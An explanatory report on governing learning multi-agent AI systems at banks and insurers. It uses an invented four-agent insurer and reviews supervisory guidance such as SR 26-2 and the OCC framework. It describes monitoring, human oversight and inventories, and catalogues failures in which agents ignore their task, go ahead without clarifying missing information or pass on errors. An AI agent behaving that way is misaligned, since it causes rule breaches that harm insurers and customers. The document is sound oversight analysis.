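# Governing learning multi-agent systems in production: monitoring behaviour, detecting failures and keeping agents within written rules

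## Learning agents and the written rules they work under

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps. Banks and insurers have begun to use agents to read applications, price loans and settle claims, work that their staff did under written rules. In some designs, several agents share one job, and some agents keep changing after release while the written rules stay the same. Governing such a system means keeping its behaviour within those rules. Safeguards include limits on what agents may do, records of what they did, statistical monitoring, tests of each change, human review and a way to shut the system down.

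Insurers have historically relied on rule-based systems, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial authorities. AI is gradually replacing or complementing these systems, with growing use in claims handling and in underwriting, the decision whether to insure a risk and on what terms. In a rule-based system, a programmer turns a written rule such as "refer anything over $5 million" into code, which applies the rule the same way until someone edits it. By contrast, an agent that learns from examples or outcomes acquires a decision rule, a mapping from situations to actions that nobody wrote down. That decision rule can diverge from the organisation's guideline (its written underwriting or operating rules).

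Agents also do not read guidelines as staff would. The board's June draft suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees" (Reuters, 2026). The board dropped that idea from its final guidance in October. It now asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways (CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*).

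### Agents and systems of agents

Most agents now entering business use are built on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next plan. The study divides the surrounding software into a harness, which runs the loop and may pause it for a person's approval, and a scaffold, which gives the model access to tools, files and memory. A language model that answers one prompt and stops has no loop and is not an agent. Agents do not need to contain a language model, since chess engines and self-driving cars run the same kind of loop, as does a program that has learned its decision rule by reinforcement learning,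 which means trying actions and collecting rewards.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. They may do so through a message, a call from one program to another or a file that both edit. A handoff is the transfer of a task or information from one agent to another. Two running copies of the same program count as two agents, since each works from its own context. Two scheduling assistants that write to one shared calendar meet the definition, even if nobody planned them as a system. Because each agent's behaviour depends partly on the others, testing each one alone is not enough to establish how they behave together.

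### An invented insurer

In this invented example, a commercial property insurer covers shops, workshops and small warehouses against fire, storm and water damage, and four agents handle its applications. All figures about the insurer are also invented.

- The intake agent, built on a supplier's language model, reads each application with its attachments and extracts the data into a structured record.
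- The risk agent runs a statistical model that estimates the expected loss, meaning the average cost of claims the building will produce in a year.
- The pricing agent sets the premium, and learns from which quotes the insurer wins and which it loses.
- The binding agent, also built on a supplier's language model, accepts, declines or refers the application. Acceptance binds the insurer to a contract. A referral passes the case to a person, either because the guideline requires it or because the agent is unsure.

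The agents work under a guideline with five rules:

1. Agents may accept an insured value of up to $5 million without referral.
2. No agent may accept a building whose roof is over 20 years old without an inspection.
3. The premium must lie within 15% of the actuarially calculated premium.
4. No agent may accept a business whose trade is on the list of excluded trades.
5. Agents must refer every building in a flood zone.

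The insurer treats all five as hard limits, rules that no agent may break. A senior underwriter may decide to cover a $6 million warehouse, but that decision is not open to an agent. An action that breaks the guideline is a breach whether or not a loss follows.

Suppose that in October 2026 a broker sends in an application for a bakery. The intake agent reads a form, a surveyor's letter and some photographs, and records the trade, the address, an insured value of $3.2 million and a roof that dates from 2011. The risk agent takes this record, looks up the address on a flood map, finds no flood zone and estimates an expected loss of $9,000 a year. A fixed formula, which the insurer's actuaries maintain and no agent can alter, allots 60% of the premium to claims, so the actuarial premium is $9,000 ÷ 0.60 = $15,000. The guideline allows any premium between $12,750 and $17,250, and the pricing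 agent quotes $13,800, 8% below the actuarial premium. The binding agent checks the case against the guideline and finds that the value is below $5 million, the roof is 15 years old, the premium is in range, bakeries are not an excluded trade and the building is outside the flood zones. It accepts the application, and no person has handled the case. The industry calls this straight-through processing.

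If the roof had dated from 2003, the binding agent would have had to wait for an inspection. The rule concerns the roof's age, but the form gives a year, so a program has to calculate the age before the rule can be applied. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) notes that its simplest design, in which one language model decides directly from the application text and a fixed guidebook, may miss a violation when the decisive fact has to be derived because it isn't stated in the text.

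The premium rule has a different weakness. Its 15% range is centred on a figure that comes from the risk agent's estimate, so the rule can miss errors passed from one agent to another. If the intake agent misreads the building's construction and the risk agent therefore estimates the expected loss at half its true value, a premium that is far too low will still pass.

### Four ways a deployed agent changes

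A learning agent is one whose behaviour changes after release through online updates, retraining or stored memory. When a supplier replaces the underlying model, the effect is similar, although the agent has not learned from its own work.

Online updates happen while the agent is working. The insurer's pricing agent keeps an estimate of how likely it is to win a customer at each premium, and picks the premium with the highest expected profit:

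expected profit = (premium − cost) × estimated chance of winning at that premium.

The bakery costs the insurer $12,000 a year, made up of $9,000 in expected claims and $3,000 in expenses. Between September and October the insurer won several similar customers at lower prices, and the agent raised one of its estimates.

| Premium | Profit if won | Chance, September | Expected profit, September | Chance, October | Expected profit, October |
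|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $3,000 | 30% | $900 | 30% | $900 |
| $13,800 | $1,800 | 45% | $810 | 55% | $990 |

In September the agent would have quoted the bakery $15,000, and in October it quotes $13,800. Both quotes comply with the guideline, and nobody has edited it or the program. There was therefore no new version to approve, but a long run of such steps can move prices much closer to the edge of the permitted range. The insurer decides whether the agent learns in this way, how large each step may be and which outcomes count as a success, but not the individual steps.

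Periodic retraining is easier to govern because the model changes only at set times. Once a year, the insurer refits the risk agent's model on recent claims and replaces the old version. The insurer chooses the data and the release date, and it can test the new version against the old one before anyone relies on it, so the change fits an ordinary approval procedure.

Stored memory can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. The intake agent may keep notes between cases, for example that a certain broker enters the year of the roof under "last renovation". When the next form from that broker arrives, the software adds the note to the model's input, and the agent extracts a different year than it would have without the note. If the note is wrong, the error recurs on every form from that broker. The insurer owns the memory store and can inspect, empty or switch it off, but its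 contents come from the agent's own work and from documents that outsiders sent in.

The insurer has less control over the supplier replacing the model than over any other change to its agents. The company that provides the language model behind the intake and binding agents releases new versions and withdraws old ones on its own timetable. The insurer can ask for a fixed version, but once the supplier withdraws it, the insurer must move to a model that may apply the same guideline differently, in ways that only tests will reveal. A firm that buys the whole agent as a service may have even less control, because the supplier can also change the instructions and tools around the model. Reid and colleagues count supplier risk among the new governance questions that bought-in agents raise.

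An agent's behaviour also changes when the organisation rewrites the agent's instructions or connects a new tool. The Financial Stability Board says in its final guidance, quoted by PYMNTS in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that "the actions and capabilities of agents can also change over time", especially with new tools or prompts. These edits are not learning, and the organisation controls them completely, provided that someone records them as changes.

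Agents that update their own models appear to be a minority. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 deployments and a survey of 86 practitioners with systems in use, found that 70% rely on prompting off-the-shelf models without adjusting their weights, the internal numbers set by training. Such agents change mostly through their suppliers, memory and edited prompts. Dependence on suppliers is common in finance too. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that 63% of the firms it surveyed run internal workflows on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by a few specialised companies.

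### What organisations run in 2026

Systems as closely connected as the invented insurer's are rare. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, other financial firms and start-ups about their practice up to mid-2026. These organisations had plenty of agents but seldom built systems in which agents coordinate by design, and the researchers had yet to see one deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Firms that combined agents in tightly restricted services mostly arranged them in stages. A router agent passes a customer's query to a specialist agent along with the full original context, and often only one agent is active at a time. The researchers judged that this leaves little room for miscommunication. The invented insurer lacks that protection because it passes on only the intake agent's record. Coding tools are an exception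 to the staged arrangement, since a lead agent starts several workers in parallel. The researchers thank ten people for their advice on industry practice, so their account is an informed impression rather than a count.

In the Cambridge survey, 52% of financial firms had adopted agentic AI, 29% as a pilot and 23% at a more advanced stage. Reuters printed these percentages in its story on the Financial Stability Board's June report, but they come from the survey. Fintechs, the younger technology-based firms, reported 57% adoption and traditional institutions 45%. The survey defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal through autonomous, multi-step sequences of actions. A single agent can meet that definition, so the 52% is compatible with the near absence of coordinated systems that Reid and colleagues describe. The 352 firms volunteered and rated themselves between October 2025 and January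 2026, and the researchers warn that firms more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond.

Little of this activity concerns underwriting at insurers. Only 66 of the firms surveyed were piloting or using any AI for insurance risk and underwriting, compared with 273 for process automation, though many of the firms are not insurers.

Allianz Partners has used agentic AI to cut claims processing time from days to minutes while people still make the decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, and Swiss Re's claims tool produced over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year. In *mea Underwriting Now Generally Available, Bringing Insurance-Specific AI to Every Underwriting Decision*, the vendor mea Platform describes its own underwriting product, in which agents handle intake and triage, and a system applies the insurer's guidelines and recommends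 whether to approve, refer or decline.

Designs closer to the invented insurer exist mainly on paper. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a prototype for commercial property and vehicle insurance, with several agents and a compliance engine of ten rules. Ordinary code enforces some of these rules as hard stops. Applications that pass every check go through without human involvement, and the rest go to an underwriter. The released version uses synthetic data in place of the sources it would query in production. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (Kurz, 2025) has a wider scope, modelling a whole Austrian or German insurer as a set of agents under an orchestrator, but Kurz calls the framework theoretical.

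*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a system that is deliberately not fully automated. One agent drafts a recommendation to bind, decline or refer, and a second agent challenges the draft. Neither agent's output format has a field that could trigger a binding action, so neither can commit the insurer, whatever its model produces. The invented insurer, by contrast, has given its binding agent the power to commit it, and has placed that agent downstream of a pricing agent that changes with every quote.

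## What model risk management asks for, and how far it reaches agents

Banks already use a practice called model risk management to control the programs that help them decide where money goes. Model risk is the possibility of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or used incorrectly. To manage it, a bank keeps track of the models it runs, makes someone responsible for each one and tests whether each is fit for its stated use.

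The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management in April 2011. It is known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and advances in modelling. The OCC issued the same text through a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and in its news release presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

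The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has little legal force. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They reserve the right, in a footnote, to act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too. The guidance does not cover insurers, so this report applies it to the invented insurer only as an illustration.

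### The parts of the practice

A bank starts with an inventory, a list of the models it uses or is developing. Each entry holds enough information for the bank to understand the model's risks, alone and in combination with other models. The agencies now describe the inventory as "common industry practice" and do not instruct banks to keep one. A firm needs one because it cannot check a model it has forgotten it runs. Agents make the list harder to keep. The behaviour of the insurer's intake agent depends on a supplier's model, a set of written instructions and a store of notes about brokers, so an entry that records only the model's name would leave out the instructions and the notes.

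Each entry needs a named owner. Under SR 26-2, a bank identifies the individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring, and looks for conflicts of interest between them. At the insurer, a sales director whose bonus depends on how many contracts are sold would be a poor owner for the pricing agent, because low premiums would raise the bonus this year, while the claims that show they were too low might arrive much later.

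The owner writes down the model's purpose before anyone builds it, because the purpose determines which data and tests are relevant. A model that does its original job well can still cause losses when used for another. The insurer fitted the risk agent's model to shops and small warehouses, and if it used the same model on a chemical plant, the estimate might be worthless. The agencies therefore advise further analysis and a review of existing controls whenever a bank extends a model to a new use.

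Banks then sort their models into risk tiers so that they take the most care with models whose errors would do the most harm. SR 26-2 names the factors to consider but doesn't prescribe a scale. A model's exposure is its weight in business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio it affects. Exposure and purpose determine the model's materiality. Overall model risk depends on both materiality and inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions it rests on and the weaknesses of its data. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for a change in its importance.

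Validation is independent testing of whether a model is fit for its stated use. It normally happens before first use, and under SR 26-2 it covers the soundness of the design, a comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and ongoing monitoring for signs that the model no longer performs as expected. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on its use. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, but its replacement has each bank decide the timing by considering the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

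All of this achieves little if the people who find a fault cannot get it corrected. The agencies define "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. Those experts need knowledge of the subject, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to be heard. A skilled statistician who reports to the head of pricing may soften a finding, and the management board may not act on an outside reviewer's blunt report.

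The 2011 guidance linked validators' independence to their pay and to their separation from the model's developers. In the new text, the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". A small insurer with one actuarial department would welcome that freedom, but the change also makes it easier to count a friendly colleague's review as a challenge to the model.

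A learning agent raises a problem that neither text addresses directly. Suppose a reviewer examines the pricing agent in September, when it would quote the bakery $15,000, and approves it. By October the agent quotes $13,800, and the approved version no longer exists. The reviewer can challenge what stays fixed: the method of updating, the largest step the agent may take, the outcomes it counts as success and the range of premiums it may quote. Approval then applies to a range of possible behaviour, and the reviewer has to ask whether the insurer could accept the worst behaviour in that range.

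### Which parts of the insurer's system count as models

SR 26-2 defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition was slightly wider because it omitted the word "complex" and also covered mathematical theories. The agencies now expressly exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum. They also exclude deterministic rule-based software, which always gives the same answer to the same input, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it.

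In a footnote to this definition, the agencies exclude generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's existing risk management and governance should still guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The principles do apply to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

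Applied to the insurer, the definition and its footnote divide a single workflow into pieces:

| Part of the system | Status under SR 26-2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Excluded | Runs on a language model, which is generative AI |
| Risk agent's loss model | Model | Uses statistics to estimate expected loss |
| Premium formula ($9,000 ÷ 0.60) | Not a model | Simple arithmetic |
| Pricing agent | Unclear | Estimates chances statistically, then acts on the result |
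| Ordinary code that compares an insured value with $5 million | Not a model | Deterministic rule with no theory behind it |
| Binding agent | Excluded | Generative and agentic |

Some of these answers need qualifying. The division by 0.60 is arithmetic, but the actuaries who chose 60% relied on a financial analysis of claims and expenses, and that analysis may well be a model. The loss model is clearly in scope, but its input comes from the intake agent, which is not. Because the agencies count input quality as part of a model's inherent risk, a careful validator of the loss model would have to ask how often the intake agent misreads a building's construction. The guidance therefore reaches the intake agent only indirectly, and it does not reach the binding agent at all, although that agent makes the decision that commits the insurer.

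SR 26-2 does not define "agentic", so whether the term covers the pricing agent is unsettled. There is a good case that the agent is a conventional model, because its expected-profit calculation applies statistics and economics to produce a number. Programs that learn prices by trial and error are also much older than the language-model agents the agencies probably had in mind when they wrote "novel".

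However, the pricing agent pursues a goal, issues a quote, observes what happens and changes its later behaviour without waiting for anyone. Reinforcement learning researchers have long called such programs agents. Whether the label fits also depends on how the insurer deploys the program. If the program suggested premiums to an underwriter and learned nothing between annual releases, few people would call it agentic, even with the same formula.

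The sensible course is to treat the estimate of winning chances as a model, with full validation, and to put the loop that acts on the estimate and updates it under additional controls for agents. A firm that labelled the whole program a "model" might overlook what the program is permitted to do, while labelling it all "agentic" could lead the firm to omit the statistical testing that the estimate needs.

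### The case for leaving agents out

The agencies gave only novelty and rapid change as their reason. A better argument is that validation does not fit agents well. A validator can check the loss model by comparing its estimates for a few thousand buildings with the claims that followed. The binding agent produces a decision rather than an estimate, and it may decide the same file differently from one run to the next. Its supplier may also replace the underlying model a month after the test. The OCC later recognised that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for such systems, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). If the agencies had simply declared agents to be models in April, banks might have spent much effort on tests that miss the main dangers.

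Agents are still subject to supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote to mean that excluded tools remain subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took the same view at a round table on 1 May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. She expected "other risk-management and governance practices" to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, and called for an assessment of whether the Federal Reserve's AI guidance was "fit for the future".

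Critics object that general expectations give banks little practical guidance. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must resolve many concerns about agentic AI themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak support for the argument because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so almost any later count would be a large percentage increase. The figure also covers the whole country, so it isn't evidence about banks or the effect of supervisory guidance.

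The more serious objection is that the argument from validation supports only new test methods. A bank can already give a language-model agent an inventory entry, a named owner, a written purpose and a reviewer with the power to force changes, because none of these depends on a program producing a number. The agencies excluded agents from these parts of the guidance as well as from the statistical tests, so their advice is least specific for the programs with the most freedom to act. Because "agentic" is undefined, a bank also has a reason to put that label on an inconvenient model.

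It is unclear how much leaving agents out matters, because the guidance is not binding and banks would have had the same duties either way. The guidance is useful in practice for showing risk managers and examiners what good work looks like, but for agents it only referred them to the bank's own practices. In its April bulletin, the OCC announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which suggests that the agencies regarded this treatment of agents as provisional.

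### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a supervisory framework, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses that term for technologies previously called artificial intelligence, as an executive order requires, according to the law firm Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Another law firm's report, Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and still refers banks to SR 26-2 for other models.

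The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. The table follows the OCC's list of components (2026) and the account in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Human oversight and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars, but the table lists each only once.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | Defined purpose and permitted use |
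| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover | Operational resilience |
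| Assurance | What evidence there is that controls still work | Testing; documentation; internal audit and independent challenge; supplier risk |

Much of the older practice carries over, adapted to agents. A bank may record what an agent is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it may use and which actions it may take. Mayer Brown report that the OCC suggests stating these boundaries in testable terms, and that an examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. The insurer defines a breach in the same way, so a binding agent that accepted a $5.2 million building would have broken the guideline however good the building turned out to be.

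The framework's guiding principle is that control should grow with the potential consequences of failure rather than with technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC adds an illustrative scale of four tiers. Tier 4 covers tools under full human control with no exposed customer or financial data, and Tier 1 covers critical uses in which a largely autonomous system can affect customers or money. Steptoe list seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the system comes from). The framework has no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier, according to another law firm's summary, Greenberg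 Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

The OCC addresses the framework to its examiners. It creates no new requirements, and banks need not treat AI as a separate category of risk or assess themselves against the sixteen components. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Jones Day points out that examiners may still refer to it in coming examinations. Banks that know the questions in advance will presumably prepare answers. The framework covers only institutions that the OCC supervises. State examiners have had their own AI framework, issued by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, since September.

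### Rules that reach insurers and other lenders

The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices extend to insurers. The board intended the June draft for all types of financial institutions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). It published the final version on 15 October 2026. Four practices concern governance of the whole firm, and eight cover an AI system from inception to retirement. Firms should systematically assess the materiality and risk of each use, at the start and afterwards. They should also document their use of AI and, where a system is hard to explain, consider a more explainable one or compensating controls, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the final text. The final version also recommends risk-based triggers for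 human approval.

These practices do not legally bind insurers, because the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) decisions create no rights or obligations. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard or a prescriptive approach, but strongly encouraged boards of directors to consult the practices. Their effect depends on whether national supervisors adopt them.

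National and European rules give an insurer more definite duties. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has written a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that individual states may issue. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance in 2025. Canada's federal supervisor addresses model risk in E-23, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority does so for banks in SS1/23. The EU's AI Act places duties on uses it lists as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed those duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

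| Rule | Scope | Legal force | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers' AI systems, including generative AI, in states that have issued it | Explains how existing insurance law applies; supervisors expect a written AI programme | Adopted December 2023; about half the states had issued it by late 2025 |
| EIOPA opinion | AI in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor lists as high-risk | Addressed to national supervisors; interprets existing law and adds no new duties | Published August 2025 |
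| Canada's E-23 | Models, including AI, at federally regulated banks and insurers | Supervisory expectation | Final text September 2025; takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| UK's SS1/23 | Banks and building societies with approval to use internal models for capital; not insurers | Supervisory expectation | In effect since 17 May 2024 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Credit scoring of individuals; risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance | Binding law with fines | Listed uses from 2 December 2027 |

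The hypothetical insurer sells property cover to businesses, so its pricing is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. In the EU, its supervisor would look to the EIOPA opinion, which covers fairness, data, records, explainability, human oversight and robustness in proportion to the risk. A lender in the same country that scores individual borrowers faces binding duties under the Act from December 2027. An insurer in Canada will have to include its agents in a model inventory, because E-23 treats AI methods as models and has no equivalent of the American exclusion. In a US state that has issued the NAIC bulletin, the insurer's written programme should cover the intake and binding agents as well as the loss model.

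### An inventory entry for the pricing agent

Wherever it operates, the insurer would benefit from keeping one inventory for all four agents. The entry below uses the fields Mayer Brown attributes to the OCC (owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements) and adds those a learning agent needs.

| Field | Entry for the pricing agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Joan Pritchard, head of property pricing; no sales bonus |
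| Provider | Built in-house |
| Purpose | Set the annual premium for new contracts with shops, workshops and small warehouses |
| Outside its purpose | Renewals, discounts after a quote, any other class of business |
| Permissions | Reads the application record, expected loss, actuarial premium and quote outcomes; writes one premium per application |
| Hard limit | Premium within 15% of the actuarial premium |
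| How it changes | Updates its estimated chances of winning after each quote; Pritchard approves any change to the step size or the measure of success |
| Depends on | Intake agent's record; risk agent's expected loss |
| Status | In use since March 2026 |
| Validation | February 2026, by an actuary outside the pricing department with authority to block release |
| Monitoring | Weekly report on how far quotes lie from the actuarial premium |
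| Fail-over | Switch the agent off and quote the actuarial premium |
| Tier | 1 |

The agent belongs in the top tier because small discounts add up across many contracts, even though it does little more than keep a table of winning chances and a single quote would not justify that tier. The actuarial premium for the bakery is $15,000 and the lowest permitted premium is $12,750, so the agent can give away at most $2,250 a year on that contract. Suppose the insurer sells 6,000 similar contracts a year. At the actuarial premium, each earns a profit of $3,000, or $18 million in total. If learning pushed every premium to the lowest permitted level, profit would fall to $750 per contract and $4.5 million in total, so the insurer would earn $13.5 million less a year without breaching the guideline.

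Autonomy is high as well. The agent changes its own estimates, and on a case like the bakery's no person sees the premium before the binding agent accepts. The agent's actions are also hard to reverse. The insurer can restore last month's estimates in minutes, but it has promised each customer a price for a year and cannot raise it just because its program made a mistake. Hundreds of contracts may be in force by the time a weekly report shows the trend. This is a reason against Tier 2, although a reviewer could argue for that tier because the range limits each quote.

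An assessment based only on SR 26-2 might have rated the agent lower. The portfolio's size makes the agent material, but its simple calculation keeps its inherent risk down, and neither materiality nor inherent risk directly measures how freely a program acts or whether anyone can undo the result. Consequence, autonomy and reversibility capture what the insurer has delegated and show what would lower the tier. If an actuary had to release each week's updates, and an underwriter had to approve any quote more than 10% below the actuarial premium, the agent could reasonably move to Tier 2 with the same calculation. The tier can also rise without any change to the program, for instance if the insurer let an agent that had started in Tier 2 price renewals.

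The $13.5 million is a worst case only if the actuarial premiums are right. If the bakery's true expected loss were $18,000 but the risk agent reported $9,000, the correct actuarial premium would be $30,000. The $13,800 quote would then be $16,200 too low, about seven times the shortfall the hard limit was supposed to allow.

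## How errors pass from one agent to another

An error like the halved loss estimate for the bakery can end up in a contract even though the pricing and binding agents do their own jobs correctly, because each agent mostly sees what the one before it passed on. Such failures would occur even in a system that never changed after release, though agents that learn can also fail in other ways.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known catalogue of these failures. Human experts read 150 traces (ordered records of agents' messages, tool calls and actions) and sorted the failures into 14 modes. A language model then applied the same labels to 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

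| Group of failures | Share of labelled failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores its task, repeats a step or does not recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent goes ahead without asking about missing information, or acts against its own reasoning |
| Checking | 23.5% | An agent stops too early, skips a check or checks wrongly |

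These percentages are shares of the failures found, so an insurer can't use them to estimate how likely its own system is to fail. Most of the traces also come from models of GPT-4o's generation, which is now old. The categories seem to have aged better than the percentages. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a forecasting experiment from 2026, matched two of its three case studies to these categories, but the third fitted no single category.

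A newer catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on what agents tell each other over several rounds. It draws only on exchanges that ended in a wrong answer, so it does not show how often the same patterns occur when the answer is right. An insurer that turned its categories into alarms would therefore not know how many false alarms to expect.

### Handoffs that lose information

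Suppose the insurer receives an application for a launderette, and the broker has left the year of the roof blank. The intake agent passes on a short summary: brick building, roof in good condition, insured value $2.1 million. The summary is accurate but omits the fact that the year is missing. The binding agent checks for reasons to hold the case, finds no mention of an old roof and accepts. The roof dates from 1998, so the insurer has covered a 28-year-old roof without an inspection, which is a breach.

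A structured handoff replaces the summary with a record that has fixed fields, and a program checks the record before the next agent receives it.

| Field | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Launderette | Found | Form, question 2 |
| Insured value | $2,100,000 | Found | Form, question 7 |
| Roof year | (empty) | Not found | Form, question 9 blank; no surveyor's letter |
| Roof age | (empty) | Unknown | No roof year to calculate from |

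The empty field shows that the roof age is missing, but it does not stop the case. Some programs store a missing number as zero, and a roof aged zero passes any check that flags roofs over 20 years old. A later language model may also fill the gap with a plausible year. The record therefore needs the separate status column, and the receiving program needs a rule to ask the broker or refer the case when the roof age is unknown. In the traces that Cemri and colleagues labelled, agents that went ahead without seeking clarification made up about 7% of failures, and agents that withheld information made up under 1%.

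Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, compared loose and structured handoffs between three language models that worked in sequence on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. In the loose version, each model passed on only the question and the current answer. In the structured version, software validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format. With Claude Sonnet 4 in all three roles, accuracy on 127 programming questions rose from 61.4% with loose handoffs to 97.6% with structured ones. Accuracy on 283 logic questions stayed at about 79.5%.

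The handoff probably contributed less to the programming result than it appears to. Claude answered 53.5% of those questions correctly when working alone, but about 96% as planner in the structured version, before it had handed anything over. Most of the gain must have come from that first step, perhaps from different instructions or a stricter answer format. Barrak also reports that the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models and took roughly eight to ten times as long.

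Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent designs, includes an extreme case in which a fairly small model had to list a set number of agents in a prescribed form. On one set of maths problems, 57% of the failures were outputs in the wrong format. The insurer could tolerate such failures, since a rejected record at least stops the case. A wrong value in the right format is more dangerous. If the intake agent mistakenly copies 2011 from a box marked "last renovation", the record is complete and the status reads "found", so the program accepts it.

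### Early errors that later agents accept

Once a wrong value is in the record, later agents tend to treat it as correct. The pricing agent prices the building as described and never opens the surveyor's letter. The file can then look better than a correct one because all its figures agree. The error may show only when the file is compared with others, for instance if the expected loss is half that of similar bakeries in the same street.

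A little arithmetic shows how quickly small error rates add up. Suppose each of the four agents handles 97% of applications correctly, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the case. The chance that a case comes through intact is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.885.

Of 1,000 applications, about 885 are right and 115 are wrong. In this example, a reviewing agent then checks every application at the end, and the insurer corrects every error it catches.

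| Arrangement | Correct cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Four agents, no reviewer | 885 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of the wrong cases | 977 |
| Reviewer is blind to half of the wrong cases and catches 80% of the rest | 931 |
| The same reviewer also spoils 1% of the correct cases | 922 |

The 80%, the half and the 1% are invented, but they illustrate how shared blind spots can halve the reviewer's benefit to the insurer. The 88.5% also depends on the agents' errors being independent. If all four agents failed on the same 30 badly scanned forms, the other 970 cases would come through, and the chain would do better. A reviewer would probably fail on those 30 forms as well.

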